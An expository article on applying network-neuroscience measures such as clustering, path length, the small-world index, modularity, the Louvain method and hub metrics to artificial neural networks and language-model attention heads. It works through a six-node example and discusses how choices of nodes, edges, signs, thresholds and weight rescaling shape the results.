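# Network-neuroscience measures applied to artificial neural networks: small-world structure, modularity and hubs

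## What does network neuroscience measure?

Network neuroscience treats a nervous system as a graph, which is a set of items (nodes) and the links between them (edges). The nodes may be single neurons or whole regions of cortex. Researchers can then measure how tightly a node's neighbours cluster, how many steps separate two nodes, whether the graph divides into communities, and which nodes are hubs. The same formulas apply to graphs of other things, and physicists and sociologists use them to study power grids and friendships. Since the 2010s, some researchers have also applied them to artificial neural networks, including, more recently, large language models.

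### Artificial networks in brief

An artificial neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the unit's activation, which is passed to the next layer. Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the network's errors. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and only the activations change from one network input to the next.

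Most language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information between positions in the text, so that a later word can receive information from an earlier one. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 in total. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) treats each head as a node.

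### Two ways to draw a brain

*Emerging Frontiers of Neuroengineering* (Bassett, Khambhati and Grafton, 2018) describes atlases that divide the brain's grey matter into between 50 and 1,000 regions, each of which becomes a node. The edges can be based on the physical connections between regions or on the regions' activity.

Researchers measure wiring with diffusion MRI, which records the direction in which water moves through tissue. Water moves most easily along nerve fibres, so software can trace probable fibre paths ("streamlines") and count how many run between two regions. That count, or some variant of it, is the weight of the edge in a structural connectivity network. Researchers measure activity with functional MRI, which tracks a blood-oxygen signal in every region over time. The correlation between two regions' signals is the weight of the edge in a functional connectivity network.

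Either method produces a square table called the adjacency matrix $A$, whose entry $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$. A structural matrix is mostly zeros because relatively few of the possible connections exist, while a correlation matrix has a positive or negative number in every cell (Betzel, 2020, *Network neuroscience and the connectomics revolution*). Many of these numbers are small and may be noise, so researchers often apply a threshold, either dropping every edge below a minimum value or keeping only the strongest edges up to a target share.

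A functional edge means that activity in two regions is correlated, which can happen without a direct connection if a third region drives both. To find out whether one region influences another (a relation called effective connectivity), an experimenter has to disturb the first and observe the second, or rely on a model of how activity spreads. In an artificial network, the weights give the structural connectivity and correlated activations give the functional connectivity. Researchers can read the weights directly instead of inferring them from a scan, but they still have to make many choices about how to turn them into edges.

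### Degree, clustering and path length

A six-node graph made of two triangles joined by a single edge is enough to work through every measure by hand.

```
1           5
| \       / |
|  3 --- 4  |
| /       \ |
2           6
```

A node's degree $k_i$ is the number of its edges. Nodes 3 and 4 have degree 3, and the other four have degree 2. If the edges carry weights, a node's strength is the sum of the weights of its edges. For example, if the bridge between 3 and 4 had weight 0.5 and all other edges had weight 1, node 3 would have strength 2.5. Density is the share of possible edges that are present. With $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, it equals $2m/(n(n-1))$, which here is 7/15, or about 0.47.

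The clustering coefficient concerns triangles. For each node, take all pairs of its neighbours and work out what share of those pairs have an edge between them, then average over the nodes:

$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i C_i,\qquad C_i=\frac{2e_i}{k_i(k_i-1)}$$

where $e_i$ is the number of edges among the neighbours of node $i$ (and $C_i=0$ for a node with fewer than two neighbours). Node 1 has two neighbours, 2 and 3, which share an edge, so $C_1=1$. Node 3 has three neighbours and hence three pairs, of which only the pair 1–2 shares an edge, so $C_3=1/3$. The average is $C=(4\times 1+2\times\tfrac13)/6=0.78$.

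Path length concerns the whole graph. The distance $d_{ij}$ is the number of steps on the shortest route from $i$ to $j$, and $L$ is its average over all pairs. Global efficiency $E$ is the average of the inverse:

$$L=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}d_{ij},\qquad E=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\frac{1}{d_{ij}}$$

Of the 15 pairs in the example, seven are one step apart, four are two steps apart and four are three steps apart. That gives $L=(7+8+12)/15=1.80$ and $E=(7+2+\tfrac43)/15=0.69$.

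Efficiency is useful alongside $L$ because it stays finite when a graph is disconnected. If the bridge is cut, the distance from node 1 to node 5 becomes infinite, and so does $L$. Efficiency counts such pairs as zero and falls to 0.40. Latora and Marchiori proposed the measure in *Efficient Behavior of Small-World Networks* (2001), partly for this reason. Disconnected graphs are common in practice because a strict threshold often leaves some nodes with no edges. In a weighted graph, a strong edge should count as a short one, so researchers first convert weights to lengths, for example by taking $1/w$.

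### Null models and the small-world index

These measures are hard to interpret without a baseline. A clustering of 0.78 sounds high, but part of it may come from packing seven edges onto six nodes. To find out how much, researchers compare the network with a null model, a randomised network that keeps chosen properties of the real one and scrambles the rest. If the real network has a higher value than its randomised versions, the kept properties alone don't explain the difference. The usual null model keeps the nodes, the number of edges and every node's degree. To produce one, a program picks two edges at random, say a–b and c–d, replaces them with a–d and c–b, and repeats this many times. Researchers then average the measure over a large set of such networks. The conclusion can depend on which properties they choose to keep.

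The six-node graph is so small that sampling is unnecessary. There are exactly 54 ways to connect six labelled nodes that preserve these degrees, and they come in four shapes:

| Shape | Ways | C | L | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two triangles and a bridge | 6 | 0.78 | 1.80 | 0.69 |
| Triangle and pentagon with a common edge | 24 | 0.28 | 1.60 | 0.72 |
| Two squares with a common edge | 12 | 0 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
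| Square and pentagon with two common edges | 12 | 0 | 1.53 | 0.73 |
| Average over all 54 | | 0.21 | 1.62 | 0.72 |

The two triangles are 3.7 times as clustered as the average rewiring, and their paths are 11% longer. A network is small-world if it is much more clustered than its rewirings and its paths are about as short.

The small-world idea dates from 1998, when Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz of Cornell University started with a ring in which every node was connected only to its nearest neighbours, then moved some of the edges to random destinations. Moving a small fraction of the edges greatly shortened the average path, because each moved edge gave a whole neighbourhood a shortcut, but it hardly changed the clustering. They then looked for the same pattern in real networks, including the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, the only one that had been completely mapped. Its network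 of 282 neurons had a clustering coefficient of 0.28 and an average path length of 2.65, compared with 0.05 and 2.25 in a random graph with the same number of nodes and edges.

Humphries and Gurney (2008), in *Network ‘Small-World-Ness’*, turned this comparison into a single number, the small-world index:

$$\sigma=\frac{C/C_{\text{rand}}}{L/L_{\text{rand}}}$$

Humphries and Gurney count a network as small-world when the index $\sigma$ exceeds 1, with a significance test for borderline values. The six-node graph has $\sigma=3.71/1.11=3.34$. They calculated 4.51 for the worm and 1.69 for a map of macaque cortex. *Graph theoretical analysis of complex networks in the brain* describes a human network with an index of about 2, based on scans of 124 people with the cortex divided into 54 regions.

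Comparing networks of different size or density by their raw index is risky, so the worm can't be read as two or three times as small-world as the monkey. In a purely random graph, clustering is roughly equal to density. The macaque map has a density of 0.34, and since $C$ can't exceed 1, its clustering ratio can't be much above 3. The worm's density is 0.05, which allows a ratio near 20. As density increases, the index approaches 1 however the graph is wired. The index also varies with size. Across 27 real networks, from dolphins to film actors, Humphries and Gurney found that it grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes, though these networks had a roughly constant average degree, so the larger ones were also sparser.

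The index also combines two properties into one ratio, so high clustering can hide long paths. A network ten times as clustered as its random versions, with paths three times as long, scores 3.3, about the same as the two triangles. Rubinov and Sporns (2010), in *Complex network measures of brain connectivity*, warn about this case and advise against using the index as a substitute for examining clustering and path length separately.

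A common variant puts efficiency in place of path length:

$$\text{SWI}=\frac{C}{C_{\text{rand}}}\cdot\frac{E}{E_{\text{rand}}}$$

The formula now multiplies by the second ratio instead of dividing by it, because efficiency goes up as paths get shorter. The example graph scores 3.55. Neuroscientists had already substituted efficiency for path length in *Influence of Wiring Cost on the Large-Scale Architecture of Human Cortical Connectivity*. In *Looking Inside LLMs*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the same formula for the attention heads of language models, with degree-preserving random graphs as the null model.

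### Communities and the Louvain method

A community, or module, is a group of nodes with stronger links to each other than to the rest. In the six-node graph anyone can see two. In a graph of a thousand nodes nobody can, and researchers need a score for how good a proposed division is. The usual one is modularity, the share of edge weight inside communities minus the share expected under a null model:

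$$Q(\gamma)=\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\left(A_{ij}-\gamma\,\frac{k_ik_j}{2m}\right)\delta(c_i,c_j)$$

Here $c_i$ is the community of node $i$, and $\delta$ is 1 when two nodes belong to the same community and 0 otherwise. The term $k_ik_j/2m$ is the expected number of edges between $i$ and $j$ if edges were placed at random but each node kept its degree on average. In a weighted graph, strengths replace degrees and $m$ is the total edge weight. The resolution parameter $\gamma$ is 1 in plain modularity.

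$Q$ is easier to calculate by hand one community at a time. Each community contributes its share of the edges minus $\gamma$ times the square of its share of the total degree. Each triangle holds three of the seven edges and half of the total degree, so $Q=2\times(\tfrac37-\tfrac14)=0.36$. Putting all six nodes in one community gives $Q=1-1=0$.

The resolution parameter $\gamma$ sets how finely the network is divided. With $\gamma$ below 2/7, the best division of the example is a single community of six. Between 2/7 and 7/3 it is the two triangles, and above 7/3 the triangles start to break up. Scores at different $\gamma$ aren't comparable, because $Q$ falls as $\gamma$ rises even when the division stays the same. The two triangles, for example, score 0.61 at $\gamma=0.5$ and −0.14 at $\gamma=2$. In a study of language models, Li and colleagues try 16 values of $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 2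 and keep the division with the largest $Q(\gamma)$. Taken as written, that rule will nearly always select the lowest $\gamma$, and so the coarsest communities.

Finding the division with the highest modularity is computationally hard (NP-hard, in the technical term), so in practice everybody uses an approximation. The most popular comes from Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, and takes its name from their university, Louvain. It alternates between two phases. In the first, every node starts as its own community. The program goes through the nodes in turn, takes each one out of its community, and works out how much $Q$ would gain if the node joined the community of any of its neighbours. At $\gamma=1$ the gain is

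$$\Delta Q=\frac{k_{i,c}}{m}-\frac{k_i\,\Sigma_c}{2m^2}$$

where $k_{i,c}$ is the weight of the edges from the node to community $c$ and $\Sigma_c$ is the total degree of that community. The node goes wherever the gain is largest, or stays put if no move would raise $Q$.

In the example, moving node 1 in with node 2 would increase modularity by 0.102, and moving it in with node 3 would increase it by 0.082, so node 1 joins node 2. Node 2 stays where it is. Node 3 then joins nodes 1 and 2 for a gain of 0.163, which completes the first triangle. Moving node 4 into that triangle would lower modularity, and joining node 5 or node 6 would raise it by equal amounts, so suppose it joins node 5. On node 5's turn, joining node 6 gives higher modularity than staying with node 4, so node 5 leaves and node 4 is alone again. In the second round, nodes 5 and 6 already form a pair, and node 4 joins them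 for a gain of 0.163. After that, no single move increases modularity.

In the second phase, the program shrinks each community to one node. The edges between two communities become a single edge with their summed weight, and the edges inside a community become a loop from the new node to itself. The first phase then runs again on this smaller graph. In this example the smaller graph has two nodes, and merging them would lower $Q$ from 0.36 to 0, so the method stops with the two triangles. Large graphs usually need only a few passes, and each pass produces a coarser level of a hierarchy. The result can depend on the order in which the program visits the nodes, as node 4's detour suggests, although in the original tests the order made little difference to the final $Q$.

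Fifteen years later, in a retrospective that reuses the title *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte (2023) include finding communities in random graphs among the weaknesses that the method inherits from modularity. This happens even in graphs as small as the 54 rewirings. Those with no triangles still have a division with $Q=0.12$, and the best division averages $Q=0.18$ over the whole set. The two triangles' score of 0.36 is therefore more fairly compared with 0.18 than with zero.

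The other weakness is the resolution limit. Modularity has a built-in scale, so maximizing it can merge groups that are plainly separate. The textbook example, which the 2008 paper also uses, is a ring of 30 tight groups of five nodes, with one edge from each group to the next. Dividing the ring into its 30 groups scores 0.876, but merging neighbouring groups in pairs scores 0.888, so the highest-scoring division has 15 communities. Raising $\gamma$ above about 1.36 puts the 30 groups ahead again, but this helps only if one already knows what scale to look for.

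Researchers can test whether the communities an algorithm finds are meaningful by comparing them with information that wasn't in its input. Blondel, Guillaume and their co-authors ran their algorithm on the call records of 2.6 million Belgian mobile phone customers, without including the customers' languages, and found that most of the large communities were nearly all French-speaking or nearly all Dutch-speaking.

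### Hubs

A hub is a node of unusually high degree, strength or centrality. Centrality covers several measures of how important a node is to the traffic in a graph. The most common is betweenness, the share of shortest paths between other nodes that run through it. In the example, the shortest paths between six of the ten pairs of other nodes run through node 3, so its betweenness is 0.6. Node 1 has a betweenness of zero.

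Once a graph has communities, it also matters where a hub's edges go. The participation coefficient measures this:

$$P_i=1-\sum_{c}\left(\frac{k_i(c)}{k_i}\right)^2$$

where $k_i(c)$ is the number of edges from node $i$ into community $c$. A node with all its edges in one community has $P=0$. Node 3 has two edges in its own triangle and one in the other, so $P_3=1-(\tfrac49+\tfrac19)=0.44$. With two communities the coefficient can't go above 0.5, and with $M$ communities the ceiling is $1-1/M$, which means that a change in the resolution parameter can shift everyone's participation without a single edge changing. The weighted version puts strengths in place of edge counts, and Huang and colleagues call it the "bridge score" of an attention head.

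Rubinov and Sporns use the participation coefficient to separate two kinds of hub. A connector hub has a high coefficient and links communities. A provincial hub has many edges within its own community and few outside it. The example has no provincial hub, but adding two nodes connected only to node 1 creates one. Node 1 then has degree 4, the highest in the graph, and all its edges stay inside its own community. Node 3 has fewer edges, but it is still one of the two nodes that every path between the communities passes through. Ranking nodes by degree alone would put node 1 first and miss node 3's role in connecting the communities.

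### What the measures meant for brains, and why model researchers want them

Neuroscientists use these measures to assess two abilities a brain needs, segregation and integration. Segregation is the ability to do specialised processing within tightly connected groups of regions, and neuroscientists measure it with clustering and modularity. Integration is the ability to combine the results quickly, and they measure it with path length and efficiency. A small-world network would offer both, with modules for the specialised work, shortcuts between them, and connector hubs where the shortcuts meet. Ed Bullmore and Olaf Sporns gathered the evidence in an influential 2009 review. By then, studies had reported small-world organisation in both anatomical and functional networks, at the scale of cells and of whole brains. They argued that brains may have evolved to communicate efficiently while limiting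 the amount of wiring. A year later, Rubinov and Sporns collected the formulas for the measures and released a free software toolbox that computes them.

Inferring function from these measures is a hypothesis, and it is stronger for some graphs than for others. A path in an anatomical graph is a possible route for a signal, but a path in a functional graph is a chain of correlations, which, as Rubinov and Sporns point out, may not match any flow of information along the wiring. They also describe modules in an anatomical graph as a sign of the potential for segregated processing, which doesn't show that each module does a separate job.

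Betzel, Seguin and Puxeddu (2025), in *Rethinking scale in network neuroscience*, raise a related objection to anatomical graphs of brain regions. Two brains can have identical connections between regions but different numbers of neurons on the route from one region to another, because the cells that receive a connection needn't be the cells that send the next one. A "step" therefore has a clear meaning in a complete map of neurons and synapses, like those of the worm and the fruit fly, but not in a graph of regions. The objection seems to apply fairly directly to artificial networks. A step along a weight between two units is literal, but a step between larger parts made by grouping units, or between parts with similar activity, needs to be justified.

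Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained models, came to these tools with a different problem. Their standard method is to choose a task and search for the smallest set of model parts that carries it out. In GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, researchers used this method to trace the ability to identify who receives something in a sentence (the "indirect object") to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. This explains one task in detail but leaves most of the model undescribed. Li and colleagues name two questions that the method handles badly: what the whole population of heads looks like before anyone has picked a task, and how the relations between heads change over training or from one family of models to another. Brain researchers ask very similar questions about scans of people at rest, and have built up statistics for answering them over two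 decades.

Li and colleagues call the analogy "methodological only" and don't claim that transformers work like brains. Huang and colleagues borrow somewhat more from neuroscience. They start from studies that link small-world organisation in people's functional brain networks to higher intelligence test scores, and they look for a counterpart in language models' reasoning scores. Bassett and colleagues report that early work found higher IQs in people with shorter paths in their brain wiring, but add that short paths don't appear to be the full explanation.

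## How is an artificial neural network turned into a graph?

The formulas from neuroscience apply unchanged to artificial networks. *Functional Network* (2022), a framework for interpreting deep networks, defines clustering and path length the same way *A Tutorial in Connectome Analysis* (2011) does for brains. The graphs differ much more between studies, because researchers have to decide what counts as a node, what counts as an edge, and whether edges have a direction and a sign. Some of these decisions fix the value of a measure before the network is trained.

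### Nodes

In a plain layered network (a multilayer perceptron), the obvious choice of node is the single unit, or neuron. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) and *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) both use neurons as nodes, and the second paper also includes the input pixels and the output units.

Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, are harder. They slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image, so the same weight acts at many positions. Each set of kernels produces one output map, or channel. Cunegatti, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Sparse Neural Networks from their Topology via Multipartite Graph Representations*, compare three ways to graph such a layer. Their illustration is a layer with a 3×3 image in three colour channels, 2×2 kernels and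 two output channels. It has 24 weights, and its graph can look like this:

| Nodes on the input side | Input nodes | Output nodes | Edges | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | 3 | 2 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Kernel positions | 12 | 2 | 24 | 0.26 |
| Pixels | 27 | 8 | 96 | 0.16 |

Filan and colleagues use channels as nodes, which keeps the graph small but combines four weights into each edge. Using kernel positions as nodes gives one edge per weight, but the output nodes of one layer don't match the input nodes of the next, so the layers can't be joined into one graph. Using pixels as nodes allows the layers to be joined, but the graph grows with the image size even though the weights stay the same.

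Cunegatti and colleagues tested how much the choice of graph matters by using graph measures to predict how much accuracy 1,260 image networks had lost through pruning (the removal of weights). Among networks pruned by the same amount, measures from the pixel graph explained 50 to 59% of the variation in accuracy loss, compared with 10 to 47% for the channel graph and 2 to 28% for the kernel graph. The gaps were smaller among networks of the same architecture. The pixel graph's advantage comes partly from having more predictors, because it allowed six measures that the other two didn't.

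Li and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both use a transformer's attention heads as nodes. This leaves out the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers and process each token's vector separately. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller nodes. Each node, called a neuron in the paper, is one coordinate of the hidden state, or residual stream, at a single layer. Pythia-160M, a small open model, has 768 of these nodes per layer, which form about 295,000 pairs. Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120, which form about 13 million.

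A coordinate or a neuron may not be the right choice of node, however. As He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) point out in a review of methods that neuroscience and AI interpretability could share, neurons don't match features perfectly, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A feature is a representation with a recognisable meaning, such as an edge detector in a vision model or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge in a language model. It may correspond to a direction or a rotated subspace that involves many coordinates. To find features, researchers often train a second network to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few items from a learned dictionary. The features can then serve as nodes, but the graph depends on the dictionary as well as on the model.

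Another option is to use the same nodes for every layer. In *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (2020), each node represents a unit, or a group of units, in every layer, and each layer of the network corresponds to one round of messages between the nodes.

### Edges

The simplest way to define edges is to use the network's weights. Watanabe and colleagues draw an edge wherever the absolute weight between two units reaches a chosen cut-off, and treat all edges as equal. Filan and colleagues keep the absolute weight as the strength of the edge. For two channels, they sum the absolute values of all the weights in the kernel between them (the $L_1$ norm). They got similar results when they used the square root of the summed squares instead.

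No single weight connects two attention heads, because heads communicate through the residual stream. Li and colleagues therefore multiply the matrix for what an earlier head writes by the matrix for what a later head reads, and use the size of the product as the strength of the edge. This gives an edge from each head to every head in later layers.

Edges can also come from activity. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) built both weight and activity graphs from the same image classifiers. In the weight graphs, edges can connect only units in adjacent layers. For the activity graphs, they ranked the images by how strongly each unit responded, correlated the rankings for every pair of units and squared the correlations. Any two units in the network could then share an edge, so the activity graphs were much denser.

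An activity graph also depends on what the network processes during the recording. Hod and colleagues correlate activity over a set of images. Zheng and colleagues correlate it over the tokens of a single passage, 256 to 1,024 tokens long, so each passage produces its own graph and each model has about 10,000 graphs. Li and colleagues make one graph per model from about 50,000 tokens of mixed text. They record the size of each head's output at each token, and before correlating two heads they remove the part that follows the overall size of the residual stream, which all heads share. Huang and colleagues average each head's query vector (the vector used to find relevant tokens) over the answer to a question, then measure how similarly two heads vary from question to question. The four groups therefore measure different things, although they all call their edges functional or correlational.

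The last kind of edge is a measured causal effect. The experimenter replaces the signal that passes from one part of the model to another, for example with the signal from a different input, and records how much the output changes. This is the closest counterpart to effective connectivity in the brain, and it is far easier to measure in a model because the experimenter can change any activation. Li and colleagues cite ACDC, an algorithm that automates the search for such edges. The resulting graph covers only the task chosen for the search.

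### Direction and sign

Signals in a layered network travel only forwards. Most graph studies ignore this direction, as do many studies of the brain. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) explains that researchers usually treat nervous systems as undirected graphs "for simplicity and tractability", even though synapses have a direction.

Ignoring the direction of edges can make path lengths and degree misleading. Suppose a network has three layers of four units, with every unit connected to all four units in the next layer. If edges have no direction, two units in the same layer are two steps apart, because both connect to the same units in a neighbouring layer. No signal can follow that route, because it would have to travel backwards along one of the edges. With directed edges, only 48 of the 132 ordered pairs have a path between them,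 and global efficiency drops from 0.74 to 0.30. Each unit in the middle layer also has eight edges, twice as many as a unit in an outer layer, only because it has a layer on both sides. *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory* (2024) keeps the direction and calculates incoming and outgoing strength separately.

That study also keeps the sign of each weight, so positive and negative weights can cancel when they are summed. A unit with incoming weights of 3 and −3 has an incoming strength of zero, the same as a unit with no connections. Taking absolute values gives a strength of 6 but hides whether each connection excites or inhibits the unit.

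In *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025) give evidence that ignoring the signs of weights can lose important information. They trained small networks to tell two kinds of image apart, treated each layer as a graph with positive and negative edges, and shuffled the weights in seven ways. On an easy task, telling the handwritten digits 0 and 7 apart, accuracy stayed high when they shuffled the sizes of the weights but left every positive and negative edge in place. Accuracy fell to chance when they moved the signs, even if every unit kept its number of positive and negative edges. For that task, a graph of absolute weights therefore loses the more important information. On a hard task, telling 7 from 9, shuffling the sizes while keeping the signs lowered accuracy by nearly 50 percentage points, to near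 chance, so a graph of signs alone would also lose important information.

Activity graphs face the same choice because correlations can be negative. Suppose two nodes have a correlation of −0.9. Hod and colleagues would square it and draw a strong edge of 0.81. Li and colleagues would set it to zero, which removes the edge, before looking for communities, partly because the Louvain method needs non-negative weights. Zheng and colleagues would keep it at −0.9.

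The main studies made these choices:

| Study | Nodes | Edges | Direction | Sign | Triangles possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watanabe and colleagues | Units | Absolute weight above a cut-off | Incoming and outgoing kept apart | Dropped | No |
| Filan and colleagues | Units or channels | Absolute weight or kernel norm | None | Dropped | No |
| Hod and colleagues, weights | Units or channels | Absolute weight or kernel norm | None | Dropped | No |
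| Hod and colleagues, activity | Units or channels | Squared rank correlation | None | Dropped | Yes |
| *Deep Neural Networks via Complex Network Theory* | Units | Weight | Forwards | Kept | No |
| Jankowski and colleagues | Units, one graph per layer of weights | Weight | Forwards | Kept | No |
| Cunegatti and colleagues | Units or pixels | Weights left after pruning | Varies by measure | Varies by measure | Only with skip connections |
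| *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* | Units merged across layers | Whether two nodes exchange messages | None | None | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, weights | Attention heads | Size of a matrix product | Forwards | None | Yes |
| Li and colleagues, activity | Attention heads | Correlation of output size | None | Negatives set to zero | Yes |
| Huang and colleagues | Attention heads | Similarity of query vectors, strongest pairs only | None | None | Yes |
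| Zheng and colleagues | Coordinates of one layer's hidden state | Correlation over tokens | None | Kept | Yes |

### What the architecture fixes in advance

The last column matters because the clustering coefficient counts triangles, and a plain layered network can't have any. Every edge joins an odd-numbered layer to an even-numbered one, so a walk along three edges always ends in a layer of the other kind and can't return to its starting point to close a triangle.

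The network with three layers of four units has 12 nodes and 32 of the 66 possible edges, a density of 0.48. A random graph of that density would have a clustering coefficient of about 0.48 as well, but here $C=0$. Of the 66 pairs, 32 are one step apart and the other 34 are two steps apart, so

$$L=\frac{32\times 1+34\times 2}{66}=\frac{100}{66}\approx 1.52$$

Training can't change clustering or path length as long as every weight counts as an edge. Pruning can lengthen the paths, but it only deletes edges, so it can't create a triangle. Without triangles, the graph has a small-world index of zero whatever the network has learned. In deeper networks, the shortest path between units in distant layers takes one step per layer crossed, so path length largely measures depth.

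The same restriction affects community detection. The usual methods look for groups with many internal edges, but units in the same layer have no edges between them. Dividing the 12 nodes by layer gives a modularity of −0.375. Watanabe and colleagues conclude that standard community detection doesn't suit layered networks, and instead group units within a layer if they have similar connections to the layers before and after it. Filan and colleagues let a community span several layers and score a division by its normalised cut, which is low when little edge weight crosses between communities.

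Triangles reappear in three ways. The first is a skip connection, which carries a signal past one or more layers. If each unit in the first layer of the example also connects to its counterpart in the third, the graph gains four edges and 16 triangles, and $C$ rises from 0 to 0.31. If every first-layer unit connects to every third-layer unit, $C$ is 0.57. Neither increase results from learning. Whether skip connections create triangles also depends on how the graph is built. Cunegatti and colleagues put skip connections in the same graph as the ordinary ones, which closes the triangles, while Hod and colleagues treat a unit that feeds several layers as several separate neurons, so the triangles stay open.

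Attention heads are an extreme case because the residual stream acts as a skip connection from every layer to all later ones. In Li and colleagues' weight-based graph of Llama-3.1-8B, an edge joins any two heads in different layers, so any three heads in three different layers form a triangle. Before thresholding, 97% of the possible edges are present, and the clustering coefficient $C$ is 0.97, ignoring edge direction and strength. Any transformer with 32 layers of 32 heads would have the same two values, trained or not, unless some of the matrix products were exactly zero, so all the information in such a graph is in the strengths of its edges.

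The second way is to define edges by correlations in activity, which can link any two nodes, including two in the same layer. Correlations also tend to produce triangles for purely mathematical reasons. If A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a correlation of at least 0.62. High clustering is therefore much less surprising in a correlation graph than in a graph of wiring.

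The third option is to merge nodes across layers. If the example's three layers become one set of four nodes, every node exchanges messages with every other, and both $C$ and $L$ equal 1. The network and its weights are unchanged, but its clustering rises from the lowest possible value to the highest.

### One function, many weight graphs

A weight graph leaves out the biases (the constants that units add to their sums) and the activation functions, so two networks with identical graphs can compute different things. A more serious problem is that networks that compute exactly the same thing can have very different graphs.

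The cause is the ReLU, the common activation function that turns negative values into zero and leaves positive ones alone. If its input becomes ten times larger, so does its output. One can therefore multiply a unit's incoming weights $w$ and its bias $b$ by 10, divide its outgoing weight $v$ by 10, and get the same result for every input $x$:

$$\frac{v}{10}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(10\,(w\cdot x+b)\big)=v\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x+b)$$

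Suppose a unit in the middle layer of the example has four incoming and four outgoing weights of 0.5. Its incoming and outgoing strengths are 2 each, for a total of 4. The change multiplies the incoming weights by 10, to 5, and divides the outgoing weights by 10, to 0.05, so the strengths become 20 and 0.2, for a total of 20.2. If the other units in its layer were like it before the change, it is now by far the strongest node in the layer, although the network's output is the same. With a threshold of 0.1, it would also lose all its outgoing edges and look like a dead end. The same rescaling works with any positive factor and on each hidden unit separately, so one can make almost any hidden unit look like a hub.

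Weight decay, a common penalty on the squares of the weights, makes such lopsided units unlikely in ordinary training, because the penalty is smallest when a unit's incoming and outgoing weights are of similar overall size. The risk is greater when a network is trained to score well on a graph measure. Filan and colleagues wanted to train networks to divide more cleanly into clusters, but saw that training could improve the measured division by rescaling units, which would not make the networks "any more modular in any real sense."

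They dealt with this by normalising the weights after each training step. For every hidden unit, they rescaled the incoming weights and the bias together so that the square root of their summed squares was $\sqrt2$, then rescaled the outgoing weights by the inverse factor to compensate. With a bias of zero, both versions of the example unit end up with incoming weights of 0.71 and outgoing weights of 0.35. The $\sqrt2$ is a convention chosen to suit the usual starting weights, and a different value would give different strengths. Normalising therefore removes the ambiguity without showing that these strengths are the ones that matter.

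Many convolutional networks need another correction because they use batch normalisation. This step divides each channel's values by their standard deviation and multiplies them by a learned factor. Filan and colleagues apply both operations to the weights before making the graph. Making a channel's incoming weights ten times larger then has no effect on its edges, since the standard deviation also becomes ten times larger. Increasing the learned factor and its accompanying learned constant, then shrinking the next layer's weights to match, can still change the edges without changing the network's output.

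Basing edges on products of weights is another way to avoid the problem. In the example, the route from a first-layer unit through the middle unit to a third-layer unit has a product of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 before the change and 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 after it, so the edge stays the same. The same is true within each attention head for the edges of Li and colleagues. Enlarging the matrix that reads values from the residual stream and shrinking the one that writes the result back by the same factor doesn't change these edges, because they use only the product of the two matrices. However, most transformers also have learned factors that rescale the residual stream before each layer reads it, and these allow the same kind of trade-off unless researchers first multiply them into the weights.

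Rescaling doesn't affect other kinds of edge. Multiplying a weight by a positive factor doesn't change its sign or whether it has been pruned. The correlation between two units stays the same if one of them becomes ten times as active. Causal edges don't change either, because disabling a unit has the same effect on the output before and after rescaling. Rescaling most affects graphs made from raw absolute weights, including those that apply a cut-off to the weights.

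## How far do thresholds and null models decide the result?

A correlation matrix for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B covers 523,776 pairs, almost all with nonzero correlations. If every nonzero correlation counted as an edge, the graph of this or any other model would have a clustering coefficient and a path length of about 1. Researchers therefore either drop weak edges, as most brain studies do, or use measures that account for edge strength. Both the cut-off and the null model used for comparison can change or even reverse a result.

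### Absolute and density-based thresholds

An absolute threshold keeps every edge above a fixed value, such as a correlation of 0.3. A density-based, or proportional, threshold keeps a fixed share of the edges, such as the strongest 10%. Researchers then usually treat the remaining edges as equal, although they can keep the original weights.

There is no agreed way to choose a threshold. Brain researchers set absolute thresholds in at least three ways, according to *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory* (van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer, 2010). Some keep only statistically significant correlations, some pick a value that gives roughly the average degree they want, and some take the highest value that keeps the network connected. *Analyzing complex functional brain networks* (2013) describes a "lack of consensus on the best method", and *Introduction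 to correlation networks* (Masuda, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) reaches the same conclusion.

A stricter threshold of either kind removes edges from the graph. Paths get longer, and clustering usually falls because two neighbours of a node are less likely to share an edge. Eventually the graph breaks into pieces, and many programs then calculate $L$ without the pairs that have no path between them. In the six-node graph of two triangles, cutting the bridge leaves six connected pairs, all one step apart. Such a program would give $L=1$, down from 1.80, so the graph would look better integrated after losing the only link between its halves, a problem that global efficiency doesn't have.

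When researchers compare two networks, an absolute threshold leaves more edges in the one with stronger correlations, which by itself raises its clustering and shortens its paths. A density-based threshold keeps the same share of possible edges in both, but the edges kept in the network with weaker correlations are weaker, and more of them are noise.

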